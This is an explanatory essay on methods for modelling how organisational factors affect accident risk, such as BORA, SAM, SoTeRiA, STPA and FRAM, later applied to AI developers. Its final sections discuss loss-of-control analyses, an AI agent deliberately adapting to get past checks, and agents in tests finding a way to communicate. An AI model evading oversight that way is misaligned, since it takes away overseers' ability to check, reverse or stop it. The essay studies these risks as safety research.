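An average grade has a multiplier of 1. Experts state the lowest and highest plausible probabilities of the failure, and the analyst divides these by the average probability to get the multipliers for A and F. The multipliers for the other grades are evenly spaced in between.

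Take the chat company's filter, which misses 1 harmful answer in 100 on average. Suppose experts think that it would miss 5 in 100 at the worst-run company, so that F has a multiplier of 5:

| Factor | Weight | Grade | Multiplier | Weight × multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing | 0.5 | E | 3.67 | 1.83 |
| Training | 0.3 | C | 1 | 0.30 |
| Time pressure | 0.2 | D | 2.33 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1 | | | 2.60 |

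If the best-run company's filter would miss 1 in 500, then A has a multiplier of 0.2. The adjusted figure of 2.6 in 100 looks reasonable, but a very different company could get the same one. A company with the worst possible staffing, excellent training and no time pressure would score 2.5 + 0.06 + 0.04, which is also 2.6. Adding the factors lets good training offset even an unstaffed control room.

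Sklet, Vinnem and Aven (2006), in *Barrier and operational risk analysis of hydrocarbon releases (BORA-Release)*, tried the method on a platform and concluded that it was useful for studying how local conditions affect safety barriers. They were assessing a method they had developed themselves, and finding it useful does not show that it is accurate. Engineers still use the approach, and in 2025 some adapted it to leaks of hot material in cement plants.

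Another method, the omega factor, avoids counting bad management twice by splitting the recorded failure rate. Omega is the organisational part of the rate divided by the inherent part, which is everything else. For the earlier pump, where poor maintenance causes four of the ten failures, omega is 4/6, or 0.67. For a plant where poor maintenance causes twice as many failures, the analyst doubles omega and gets 6 × (1 + 1.33) = 14 failures, of which six are still inherent. The method's weak point is that somebody has to decide which past failures were organisational, and investigators often don't look for causes beyond the technician.

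Neither method accounts for several parts failing together for the same organisational reason. The Work Process Analysis Model (WPAM), which Apostolakis helped to develop in the 1990s, tries to do so. Analysts choose a routine such as corrective maintenance and break it into tasks, from deciding which repairs come first to checking the finished work. They rate the plant on the organisational factors that each task depends on. Then they go through the combinations of failures that would cause an accident. Where parts in one combination, such as a pump and a valve, depend on the same routine, the analysts raise the probability that both fail. This partly accounts for dependence between different kinds of parts.

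All three methods leave the list of scenarios unchanged. Peters and colleagues ask whether organisational factors can also lead to fundamentally different accidents, and suggest looking for such accidents in the histories of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At Texas City, the reviewers had already dismissed overfilling as not credible, so an analyst would have had no probability of overfilling to adjust.

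### From policy to error

A grade of D for time pressure doesn't explain how the pressure leads to a failure. In 1992 David Embrey, a British specialist in human error, proposed a network with several layers. Company policies, such as how managers learn from past incidents, affect working conditions such as training and the quality of procedures, which in turn affect how often people make errors. Experts estimate the probability of each condition given the ones above it, and the analyst works down from the policies to calculate the probability of an accident.

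Dean Murphy and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell worked in the other direction in their SAM framework (System-Action-Management), published in 1996. They start with the equipment, ask which human actions change its chance of failing, and then ask which management choices change those actions. In symbols:

P(failure | management) = sum over all actions of P(action | management) × P(failure | action)

Suppose that engineers at the chat company update the filter every month, and are supposed to run a full test before each release. After a full test, the chance that they release a broken filter is 1 in 200. If they skip the test, it is 1 in 20. With a bonus for releasing on time, they skip it 40 percent of the time, and without the bonus 10 percent:

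with the bonus: 0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.023

without the bonus: 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0095

Abolishing the bonus would cut the number of broken releases by more than half. The company could also check most of these figures, unlike a grade of D, against its own records, which should show how often engineers skipped the test and how often a release turned out to be broken.

The hard part is predicting what people will do under a policy the company hasn't tried. Murphy and Paté-Cornell offered three models of how people form an intention. In one, people weigh costs and benefits. In another, they do so with limited information and attention, and in the third, they follow rules. A separate model covers whether they carry out the intention correctly. The choice of model can determine the prediction, since a bonus would tempt an engineer who weighs costs and benefits but not one who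 always follows the test procedure. Murphy and Paté-Cornell illustrated the framework with a hypothetical case of transporting hazardous materials, so it couldn't show which model predicts behaviour best.

### Modelling the whole organisation

By the 2000s there were many such frameworks and little reason to prefer one over another. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi (2007), in *On the Theoretical Foundations and Principles of Organizational Safety Risk Analysis*, complained that without principles rooted in theory and evidence, "all models look equally good, or equally poor". Her dissertation introduced the Socio-Technical Risk Analysis (SoTeRiA) framework. She later reviewed the debate with Pence under the name Zahra Mohaghegh.

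SoTeRiA separates safety culture from safety climate, which is how staff perceive safety at work. The organisation's practices, such as training and hiring, come between the two. Climate affects how individuals and groups perform, and their performance affects the equipment. Regulators, the business environment and the weather act on the organisation from outside.

No single technique could calculate all of this, so Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi combined several. Fault trees and event sequence diagrams represent the technical system, and a Bayesian network represents uncertain influences. She modelled changes over time with system dynamics, a kind of simulation built from feedback loops, which a standard Bayesian network can't contain. She applied the combination to airline maintenance, including how an airline's finances in turn affect its safety. The combined model resembles a real organisation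 much more closely than a column of grades does, but an analyst has to supply far more numbers.

### One example worked through

Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues tried to supply some of these numbers in *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors* (2019). They estimated the probability of one factor, poor training at a nuclear plant.

They began with a diagram of about twenty influences on training, such as how well the instructors know their subject and how well the plant keeps its training records. At least three documents (academic papers, industry procedures or regulatory standards) had to support each arrow in the diagram. For each document, the analyst chose numbers between 0 and 1 for the credibility of the source, the strength of the influence it describes, and the analyst's own confidence in the subject. To keep the numbers consistent,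 the analyst used a scale of phrases adapted from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which "likely" covers 0.66 to 0.90 and counts as 0.78.

One arrow runs from the analysis of what a job involves to the assessment of what trainees already know and can do. Three documents supported it:

| Document | Credibility | Strength | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official government document, revised in 2014 | 0.945 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
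| International document, over 30 years old | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| A third document | 0.945 | 0.995 | 0.78 |

The weight of each document is its credibility times the analyst's confidence. The confidence is the same in all three rows, so it cancels out, and the weighted average of the strengths is

(0.945 × 0.78 + 0.78 × 0.78 + 0.945 × 0.995) / (0.945 + 0.78 + 0.945) = 0.86

In the model, a good job analysis leads to a good assessment of trainees 86 percent of the time, but the passages behind that figure contain no frequencies. The older document explains that a job analysis produces a list of typical tasks, from which one can work out the skills needed. The analyst read this as "likely" and entered 0.78. The 86 percent is a correctly calculated average of such numbers, which reflect one person's impression of how firmly the documents are worded.

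Pence and colleagues then combined the arrows with the formula that Murray and colleagues use for independent routes into a network. For the delivery of training, this gave the following probabilities:

| Training procedures | Instructors | Chance that training is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 2% |
| Good | Poor | 7% |
| Poor | Good | 13% |
| Poor | Poor | 50% |

The last row looks generous, since it gives poor instructors with poor procedures an even chance of delivering good training. Pence and colleagues caution that these figures indicate the quality of a programme's elements and don't directly predict its success. Using the whole diagram, they calculated a probability of 0.0296 that training is poor, or about 3 in 100.

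This figure describes plants in general. For one plant, the researchers used a computer to search about 15,000 reports of incidents and safety problems that staff had filed over a year, and to count how often keywords for the factors in the diagram appeared, separately and together. They then divided the counts by the number of reports. Using these frequencies in the same diagram gave a probability of 0.00023, or about 1 in 4,300.

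The two estimates differ by a factor of almost 130. Pence and colleagues treated them as independent evidence about a single true value and merged them by Bayesian updating, which produced a distribution with a median of 0.0039. To set how far off either estimate might be, they assumed bounds of 0.005 and 0.1, although the estimate from the plant's reports is less than a twentieth of the lower bound. A gap this large suggests the two figures measure different things. One is an opinion about how often training programmes are poor, and the other is roughly how often incident reports mention training problems.

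Pence and colleagues recognise that the second figure depends on what staff report. At Texas City, where fear discouraged reporting, a keyword search would have found fewer training problems than there really were, and the refinery's score would have improved. They propose this correction:

P = (reported training problems / all reports) × (all reports / occasions when operators had to act) × (real training problems / reported ones)

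Suppose that 30 of the 15,000 reports mention training, that the real number of training problems was 90, and that operators had to act 100,000 times that year. The uncorrected figure is 30/15,000, or 0.002. The corrected figure is 0.002 × 0.15 × 3 = 0.0009. The correction lowers the estimate, even though staff left out two-thirds of the problems, because most operator actions produced no report. Nobody knew the real number of training problems at the plant, and Pence and colleagues left both missing quantities to future research.

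They also hadn't yet connected the result to the human error rates in a PRA. To see what that step might do, take SPAR-H, a method that many US nuclear analysts use for human error. It multiplies the chance of a wrong diagnosis by 10 when operators have little training and experience. If poor training counts as "little" and anything else as normal, the average chance of a wrong diagnosis rises by nine times the probability of poor training:

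| Source of the estimate | Probability of poor training | Increase in wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 0.0296 | 27% |
| Both, merged | 0.0039 | 3.5% |
| Plant reports | 0.00023 | 0.2% |

So the choice of source determines whether training affects the result. The average also obscures the case that should worry a regulator, a plant where training is poor and every diagnosis is ten times as likely to be wrong.

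A year later, a further study for Pence's dissertation widened the range again. He used text mining on the event reports that US nuclear operators send to the NRC. With the training diagram from the earlier study, he estimated the probability of poor training quality at 7 in 10 million, about 42,000 times lower than the estimate from documents. Training in the industry can't have improved that much between the two studies. Until researchers agree on which events to count and what to divide them by, the estimate will depend mostly on which texts they search.

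Pence and colleagues say their figures are only for demonstration, and they put more emphasis on ranking the factors. For each factor, they calculated how much the probability of poor training would fall if that factor were certain to be good. Programme design came first at 27 percent, followed by training procedures at 26 percent and instructors' performance at 22 percent. But the nine factors on one level of the diagram all scored between 11.7 and 12.0 percent. The instructors' knowledge and the setting of the lessons are unlikely to matter almost equally, so a factor's score probably depends largely on where it sits in the diagram.

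Work since 2025 has extended the models more than it has tested them. In *Identification and Conceptual Modeling for Organizational Factors Affecting Operational Safety*, Cheng, Tabibzadeh and colleagues (2025) compiled a new list of organisational factors and suggested using a Bayesian network to connect them to operating crews' errors. They call their model a "first step". Mohaghegh's SoTeRiA laboratory at the University of Illinois lists, under AI-based predictive maintenance, a 2025 conference paper on how organisational factors interact with human performance and physical failures. Another of the laboratory's 2025 papers is about validating models of maintenance and wear "in the absence of maintenance performance data", and the whole field has a similar shortage of data.

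### How much do plants differ?

One way to judge these methods without a theory of organisations is to ask how much room there is for an organisational effect. If every plant had the same failure rates, culture could hardly be changing them. Peters and colleagues compared a few plants with the industry as a whole:

| Equipment | Plants with few failures | Plants with many failures | Whole industry |
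|---|---|---|---|
| Motor-operated valves that failed to open or close | 0 in 7,044 and 1 in 11,639 | 14 in 3,844 and 18 in 7,072 | 554 in 725,900 |
| Standby turbine-driven pumps that failed to start | 0 in 1,413 and 0 in 551 | 8 in 244 and 9 in 359 | 144 in 26,582 |

At the plant with 14 failures, valves failed 3.6 times per 1,000 demands, almost five times the industry rate of 0.76. The worst pump failure rate was about six times the industry's.

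Chance can explain some of the good records. At the industry's rate, a plant would complete 7,044 valve demands without a failure about 1 time in 200, and with dozens of plants in the country, one such record isn't very surprising. But at the same rate, a plant would have 14 or more failures in 3,844 demands only about 3 times in a million, so something about the plant that did, or about its records, must have been different.

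Peters and colleagues note that plants report this information voluntarily, so differences in reporting could well account for part of the fivefold gap. A conscientious plant that records every sticking valve would look worse than one that records only outright failures. The plants may also differ in the age and design of their valves. Because the gap combines all these effects, an analyst can't use it to work out how much to adjust for culture. It does suggest that a multiplier of 50 for ordinary equipment would be hard to defend.

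The risk of an accident that requires several failures depends partly on whether the same plants do badly on everything. If one plant had both the worst valve record and the worst pump record, its chance of losing one of each would be 4.8 × 6.1, or about 29, times what industry averages imply. If the bad records belong to different plants, no plant's risk is that high. Peters and colleagues suggest investigating these correlations between failure records. This seems like one of the more promising ideas in the field, since it needs only records that the industry already collects.

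### What staff think of their plant

Surveys measure culture more directly. In the summer of 2010, the US nuclear industry surveyed staff at 63 sites, 97 percent of the country's operating plants. It invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. Of these, 48 percent responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. They rated statements on a scale from 1 to 7, for example about whether safety came before production. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared each site's average rating with its safety record in 2010 and 2011.

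They measured the relationship with correlation coefficients, which run from −1 to 1. Zero means no straight-line relationship, and here a negative value means that sites with better culture scores had fewer problems. Peters and colleagues reproduced four of the results for 2011. The last two columns of this table translate them into plainer terms:

| Safety record in 2011 | Correlation with culture score | Variation shared with culture score | Chance that the better-scoring of two sites has the better record |
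|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection findings about human performance | −0.12 | 1% | 54% |
| Inspection findings about spotting and fixing problems | −0.27 | 7% | 59% |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.27 | 7% | 59% |
| Extra oversight by the NRC | −0.30 | 9% | 60% |

The third column is the square of the correlation. The last column assumes that scores and records follow bell curves, which is only roughly true. If you used the survey to guess which of two plants would have fewer emergency shutdowns next year, you would be right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. With only 63 sites, the correlations are imprecise, and the true value behind −0.30 could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.06 to −0.51.

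These four results are a selection from the 22 correlations with the overall score that Morrow and colleagues tested, eleven for each year. The strongest for 2011 was −0.45, for chemical impurities in the plant's systems. Over both years, 13 of the 22 were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about one. The relationship is therefore real but weak, which is more encouraging than Pence and Mohaghegh's report of no link with accidents. The accident rate in this study counts injuries to workers, and Texas City showed that injury rates can't be relied on to measure the safety of a plant.

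Morrow and colleagues state that their data can't show whether culture causes the better record. Staff may rate a plant's culture lower because they know it has frequent shutdowns. A rich owner could pay for both good equipment and contented staff. Some of the safety measures also partly measure opinion. One counts the concerns that people, mostly staff, take to the NRC, and employees who distrust their managers enough to do that will probably report that distrust in a survey too. The correlations were mostly stronger in the year of the survey than in the following year, as you would expect if problems affect opinions at least as much as opinions predict problems. But the link with NRC oversight became significant only in the following year, as it might if a weak culture takes time to cause visible trouble.

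Splitting culture into parts didn't help much. Morrow and colleagues used nine separate scores to predict each measure, and the scores explained 23 to 52 percent of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. But nine scores can fit 63 sites fairly well by chance. After the usual correction for this, they explained essentially none of the variation in five of the eleven measures for 2011. Some of the individual effects were also the opposite of what one would expect. With the other eight scores held equal, sites whose staff thought that safety took priority had more complaints to the NRC. An analyst who used that effect in a risk model would estimate that giving safety priority increases risk.

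An unplanned shutdown is one of the few measures in the survey study that a nuclear PRA already includes, because it can be the first event in an event tree. In 2010 sites averaged 1.05 unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, with a standard deviation of 1.27, and the correlation with culture was −0.37. If that correlation were entirely causal, a site one standard deviation below average on culture would have 0.37 × 1.27 = 0.47 more shutdowns, an increase of 45 percent. This is probably the closest the survey comes to showing how much to adjust a PRA input for culture, and it does not show whether the cooling systems would work after the shutdown.

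### When caution has mixed effects

A knob also needs a direction. Most methods assume that a better safety culture lowers the risk, but Peters and colleagues list three cases in which good traits had uncertain effects on the public:

- At Turkey Point in Florida in 1992, the year Hurricane Andrew hit the plant, concern for workers' safety kept staff indoors.
- At Point Beach in Wisconsin in 2000, concern for workers' safety led to a reactor trip, which is a sudden shutdown.
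- At Blayais in France in 1999, worry about the millennium computer bug led operators to shut down in a non-standard way.

All three decisions look like signs of a good culture and may well have been right, but each may also have slightly raised one risk while reducing another. Workers who stay indoors can't attend to equipment outside. Every sudden shutdown relies on cooling systems to start and keep running, and an unusual shutdown puts the plant in a state that staff may have practised less. A single score for caution can't represent this trade-off, but an event tree with a branch for the decision could.

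Training is complicated in the same way. Peters and colleagues distinguish practising for particular scenarios from learning general habits, such as checking several different instruments. They also distinguish preparing for the worst case from preparing for milder, more likely ones. Two plants could spend the same number of hours on training and be ready for different accidents, so grading the amount of training would not capture this difference.

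### A single score for AI systems

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, whose literature search found no organisational term in the usual risk equations, proposed one themselves. Their variable, socio-technical alignment or STA, describes how well an AI system, its human operators and the organisation's processes work together. They put it in front of Kaplan and Garrick's table of scenarios, likelihoods and consequences:

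R = STA × {(sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, n

STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value below 1 lowers the risk, 1 leaves it unchanged, and a value above 1 raises it. STA depends on three scores, for technology, people and organisation. The technology score covers, for example, how clearly the developers explain the system's limits. The people score covers operators' competence and trust in the system, and the organisation score covers safety culture and training. All three have to be good for STA to fall below 1, so good training can't make up for an empty control room as it can in BORA. But Flehmig and colleagues give no formula for combining the scores and don't specify how much each should count.

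The variable can't do much of what an organisational factor is for if the equation is a multiplication, which is the obvious way to read it. It would multiply every scenario's risk by the same number, so it couldn't change which danger an analyst would deal with first. It could at most double the risk, while the worst valve record in the NRC's comparison was nearly five times the industry's rate, and a rushed company with two safeguards can be 11 times as dangerous as its test results imply. Yet it could reduce the risk almost without limit, since a score of 0.01 would cut it to a hundredth. Doubling also fails for likely events, because a probability of 0.6 would become 1.2.

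Flehmig and colleagues write only that the sign "indicates interaction", not that it means multiplication. The equation therefore avoids these objections, but it also can't be used to calculate anything.

Their case study is also qualitative, and it is better than the equation. It looks at ships refuelling with liquid hydrogen, where an AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds. If it warns the operators in time, they can act before an automatic emergency shutdown is needed. Flehmig and colleagues compare a basic design with one that adds two safeguards, a monitor for the AI system and a check on the data it receives. By the usual reasoning, the safeguards lower the risk because the AI system misses fewer leaks. But if nobody explains the monitor well, or it contradicts the AI system and the operators' own judgement, the operators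 may respond worse than they would with the basic design.

An ordinary event tree can show this with invented numbers. Suppose that the AI system in the basic design misses 5 percent of dangerous leaks, and that operators fail to deal with 10 percent of the leaks it warns them about. The emergency shutdown then has to work in

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145

of all dangerous leaks. With the added safeguards, the AI system misses only 1 percent. If the operators do as well as before, the shutdown has to work in 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.109 of cases, an improvement of a quarter. But if the extra alarms confuse them and they fail 20 percent of the time, the figure is

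0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.208

and the design with more safeguards relies on the emergency shutdown 43 percent more often. The operators' failure rate has to rise only from 10 to about 14 percent to cancel the benefit.

This calculation needs no new variable. In their event tree, Flehmig and colleagues mark the AI system's prediction and the steps that follow from it as influenced by people and organisations, but leave the emergency shutdown unmarked. Their case therefore supports adjusting particular branches, as Murphy and Paté-Cornell do, more than using one score for the whole system. They accept that the case isn't enough for formal validation, and want to develop measurable stand-ins for the three scores next. For now, the variable is most useful as a reminder to ask about operators and managers before adding another alarm.

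An AI developer would find BORA difficult to use today because it starts from an industry average, and AI companies have no shared record of safeguard failures comparable to the 725,900 valve demands. Text mining would depend on how freely staff report problems. A culture grade from employees or outside raters would be no easier to convert into a failure rate than the 2010 survey. The developer could more easily count particular decisions and their results in its own records. For example, it could count how often engineers skip a test before a release and how often a fault follows a skipped test. Even one year of such counts would give an analyst a measured link between something an organisation does and a failure in its system. Pence and colleagues did not have such a link for training.

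## Can organisational causes be analysed without probabilities?

Analysts can use several safety methods to search an organisation for decisions and conditions that could lead to harm, without assigning probabilities to them. This search comes before any counting, because a company can count how often its engineers skip a test only if somebody has already realised that skipped tests are dangerous. The method that AI researchers have started to use most seriously is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Leveson described in 2004.

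### An explosion in which the safety devices worked

Leveson starts from the idea that an accident can happen while every part does what its designers intended. Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst, and they warmed it with a liquid called ethylbenzene. The liquid unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to control. An analyst drawing a fault tree would have listed the automatic system as a safeguard, yet it contributed to the explosion by working as intended.

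Leveson explains the accident by what people believed and who should have corrected them. Designers and operators thought that ethylbenzene couldn't react with the catalyst, because scientists had once shown that it didn't. The catalyst's composition had changed since then, and nobody had repeated the tests, although the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants. The operators had written the start-up instructions without the necessary experience, and no safety expert had reviewed the instructions. Government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right documents.

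She therefore treats safety as a problem of control and not only of failure. Her model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), consists of loops in which a controller gives orders to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller can be a person, a computer program or a committee, and it acts on a "process model", its picture of the process's current state. Accidents happen when the orders no longer keep the process within safe limits, as at Moerdijk, where the equipment was sound but the process model was years out of date.

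STAMP still treats component failure as one cause among several. It also treats managers as controllers, and for them Leveson adds three ordinary principles of management: responsibility for the task, authority to give the necessary orders, and accountability for the result. She defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safe limits, not by probability and severity. So, by design, a STAMP analysis does not produce a risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense.

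### A committee approves a release

STPA is the four-step procedure for applying this model before anything has gone wrong. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. Suppose the chat company from the earlier examples has a release committee, which must approve each new version of the service before customers can use it.

**Losses and hazards.** The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes that the company and others want to prevent. Here the loss is that someone is seriously harmed through the service. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. Here it is that customers can use a version whose safeguards are too weak for what the model can do. The analyst restates this hazard as a rule for the whole system: the company must never offer such a version.

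**The control structure.** Next the analyst maps who controls what:

| Controller | Orders it gives | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Sets the committee's duties, budget and bonuses | A summary from the committee every quarter |
| Release committee | Approves versions and withdraws approval | A test report, by way of the head of product |
| Engineers | Put versions into service and take them out | Usage and error records |

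Drawing the map can by itself expose a gap. Customers who see the service do something dangerous complain to the support staff, who don't report to anyone in the table.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst then takes each order in turn and looks for circumstances in which it would create the hazard. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways this can happen. For the order "approve this version", they could be:

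| Type | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The committee doesn't approve a version that repairs a dangerous fault, so customers go on using the faulty one |
| Given wrongly | The committee approves a version although its filter misses too many harmful answers |
| Given too early or too late | The committee approves a version before the testers have finished |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The committee leaves its approval in force after engineers have replaced the model |

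The case in the top row is easy to miss because people tend to think of a refusal as the safe choice. Checking all four types for every order is tedious, but it makes the analyst consider such cases.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal way of doing this, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set it out as four cases. Applied to the early approval, they might give:

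- The committee has accurate information and approves too early anyway. Its members know that the testers need another week, but they lose a bonus if the launch slips into the next quarter.
- The committee's information is wrong or late. The head of product shortens the test report and leaves out the tests that nobody has run yet.
- The committee rightly refuses, but its refusal has no effect. The release software follows a timetable and never checks for an approval.
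- The engineers obey the refusal, but the danger remains. A business customer received a trial copy a month ago and is still using it.

In the bonus scenario, the board's decision about pay leads to an early approval, which leaves customers with an untested filter. The analyst has traced a weak safeguard to an incentive without estimating any probabilities, and can now write requirements for the board and the testers. The board must not tie committee members' pay to launch dates. The testers must send the committee a list of unfinished tests directly, so that nobody who wants the launch can edit it.

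A requirement of this kind would have suited NASA, where each level of review depended on the project teams for its information. But the analyst can trace the early approval to the bonus only because the map includes the board. If the analyst had mapped only the engineers and the model, the approval would have looked like an error of judgement by the committee, or would not have come up at all.

### Levels and ordinary variation

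Two other methods can be used for part of the same analysis. AcciMap is based on Rasmussen's levels, which run from government down to the work itself. Investigators write each cause of an accident on the level where it arose and draw arrows to the causes it influenced further down. An AcciMap of Texas City might start with OSHA's choice to inspect by injury rate and BP's cost-cutting target. Below these would come the smaller training department and the missing test procedures, and at the bottom the liquid-level instrument that misread. The map fits on one page, which is useful for showing a board how its decisions are connected to equipment failures. Leveson objects that such maps give investigators little help in choosing which factors to include.

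FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which Erik Hollnagel published in 2012, suits accidents in which nobody did anything unusual. The analyst describes each activity by up to six features: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it, and how much time it has. The output of one activity is often an input or a control for another, so variation in one can spread to others.

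At the chat company, testers sometimes finish a day late. In busy weeks the committee reads summaries instead of full reports, and engineers sometimes put several changes into one release. Everyone considers this normal. Occasionally all three happen in the same week, and a fault gets through that any one of the checks would usually have caught. Hollnagel calls this resonance. A FRAM analyst looks for such combinations of normal variations in work, whereas an STPA analyst looks for unsafe orders.

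### What AI companies' public documents leave open

In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA, FRAM and a third method to a generic AI developer that uses an AI agent to write its own code. They examined the danger that staff could no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the agent's changes. They chose not to estimate probabilities because they think every stage of the usual calculation fails for this kind of risk. There is no accepted way to divide the risk into steps, no catastrophe has happened that could be used to estimate a rate, and tests of whether a model is inclined to evade control are still immature.

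The third method Carlucci and colleagues used was STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which engineers normally apply to a description of a system they have yet to build. AI developers don't publish such a description, so the team wrote one from current law and the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They then turned it into a table of 21 rows. Each row names a controller, the order it gives, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. Where the documents didn't supply an entry, the team wrote "absent".

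This produced about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents were fairly detailed on technical controls and much thinner on who is in charge of them. Four actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive systems the AI may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and writing the quarterly summaries of it
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
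- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

California's SB 53 requires the quarterly summaries and the incident reports, so an outsider might expect to learn who is responsible for them. The documents also describe several controls that enforce rules, but do not identify who writes or updates those rules.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that an executive-level safety officer can allow a model into temporary use inside the company before a full audit is complete, but they found no matching authority to reduce a model's use. Another row of their table has the same officer making decisions that can restrict how widely the company deploys a model, so the gap is only that the documents don't name anyone to pull back a model already in use. The table also contains no feedback for either of the officer's decisions, so the documents don't explain how the officer would learn that one of them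 had been a mistake.

Carlucci and colleagues stress that a company may have appointed someone to each of these tasks without publishing it. Their developer is also a composite, so a gap in the table may not exist at any of the three companies whose documents they used. An outsider can conclude that the published account is incomplete, and that a company could easily fix this by naming the person responsible or explaining why nobody is needed.

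The question of who may pause a model soon became practical. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began to write clearer rules on who could stop a test run, which suggests that its existing rules were not clear enough. This is one match out of about 50 items, at one company, so it shows that a gap found on paper can also exist in practice, but not how often that happens.

In the FRAM part of the study, Carlucci and colleagues had no probabilities, but they found the same dependence between safeguards that made the rushed chat company 11 times as dangerous as its test results implied. In the generic company, leaders and the safety team set the policies that govern how developers work, what the AI may do and how reviewers check its code. Over months, exceptions to the permissions pile up, and review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable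 by itself, but they all respond to the same pressure to get more done, so several safeguards weaken together.

Carlucci and colleagues could not confirm that any of this happens, because FRAM is designed for analysts who watch people work and they had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best, so it doesn't cover an AI that deliberately adapts its behaviour to get past the checks.

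### More general AI

Human factors is the study of how people work with technology and with each other. Paul Salmon, a human factors researcher at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, wants to apply its methods to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could solve problems in as many areas as people can. In 2023 he and nine colleagues described how the field could help. Salmon thinks the AGI itself is only part of what needs designing. Governments would need new laws, standards and certification, and companies would need new training, supervision, risk controls and emergency procedures. He wants this work to begin before AGI exists.

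Some of his colleagues were less hopeful. Peter Hancock expected companies to follow human-factors advice when it helped profits and to drop it when it threatened them. That is itself an organisational risk, which the field can't remove by improving its methods. Scott McLean pointed out that most of the methods describe a system at a single point in time and take a long time to carry out. He also doubted that methods built on a hierarchy, such as STAMP, would fit future systems organised more like networks.

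*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) runs into the same difficulty. It provides prompts to help analysts find causes specific to AI, including causes in governance and organisational structure, but develops them only for a simple arrangement with one controller and one process. It leaves systems of many agents, systems that modify their own training and systems with no single controller for later, and treats whether the approach would work for AGI as an open question. OpenAI's tests in July involved about 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, so the tests would already have gone beyond that simple arrangement.

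### A comparison at a fertiliser plant

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is the standard hazard review in the process industry. A team of specialists goes through a plant's design and considers what would happen if conditions departed from the plan, for example if a pipe had no flow. Like STPA, HAZOP isn't probabilistic, so comparing the two shows which finds more of the hazards.

Leveson reports a 2022 comparison that she considers the most scientific so far. A HAZOP team had reviewed the system that removes carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant before the plant opened. The team was multidisciplinary, its leaders had decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results. The team's review produced 436 actions. After the plant opened, it had a costly hydrogen fire, partly because the design did not cut off a gas supply valve when another unit shut down. HAZOP had not identified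 the need for this.

A second team applied STPA to the same system. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. Its members had over ten years' experience with their method but knew the plant less well than the HAZOP team. They knew nothing about the fire and could use only information from before the plant opened. According to Leveson, only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrections that the plant later made. Both teams found ordinary equipment faults such as a blocked valve. The HAZOP results were weaker on missing logic in automatic controllers, conflicting commands, gaps in training and procedures, and shared causes that defeat back-up equipment.

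This is good evidence that STPA can find things that a competent HAZOP misses, but much weaker evidence that STPA is the better method overall. The researchers used a system in which HAZOP had already missed the cause of an incident, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA on that incident. A fairer test would take incidents at random, including some that a HAZOP team had foreseen and an STPA team might have missed. Leveson also gives no count of the STPA team's recommendations to compare with the 436, which matters because a team that recommended changing almost everything would also have anticipated the fire.

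The evidence is also not fully independent. Leveson created STPA, and John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with her, appears to have co-written the comparison. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons exist and asks for more.

The comparison also doesn't show that an STPA team would have found an organisational cause, such as a bonus scheme or a committee that nobody reports to. The fire was caused by a flaw in the design of an automatic system, not by anything of that kind.

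### Would another analyst find the same causes?

STPA takes a lot of judgement about which losses matter, where the system ends and who counts as a controller. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw a different map and find different hazards. They don't regard this as a defect, since the methods are meant to make such judgements open to checking. Their own STPA map, for example, has three controllers (the safety staff, the software engineers and the AI agent) and no executives or board. Their list of causes includes staff who know the safe action but face a disincentive to take it. With this map, they couldn't trace that disincentive to whoever had created it.

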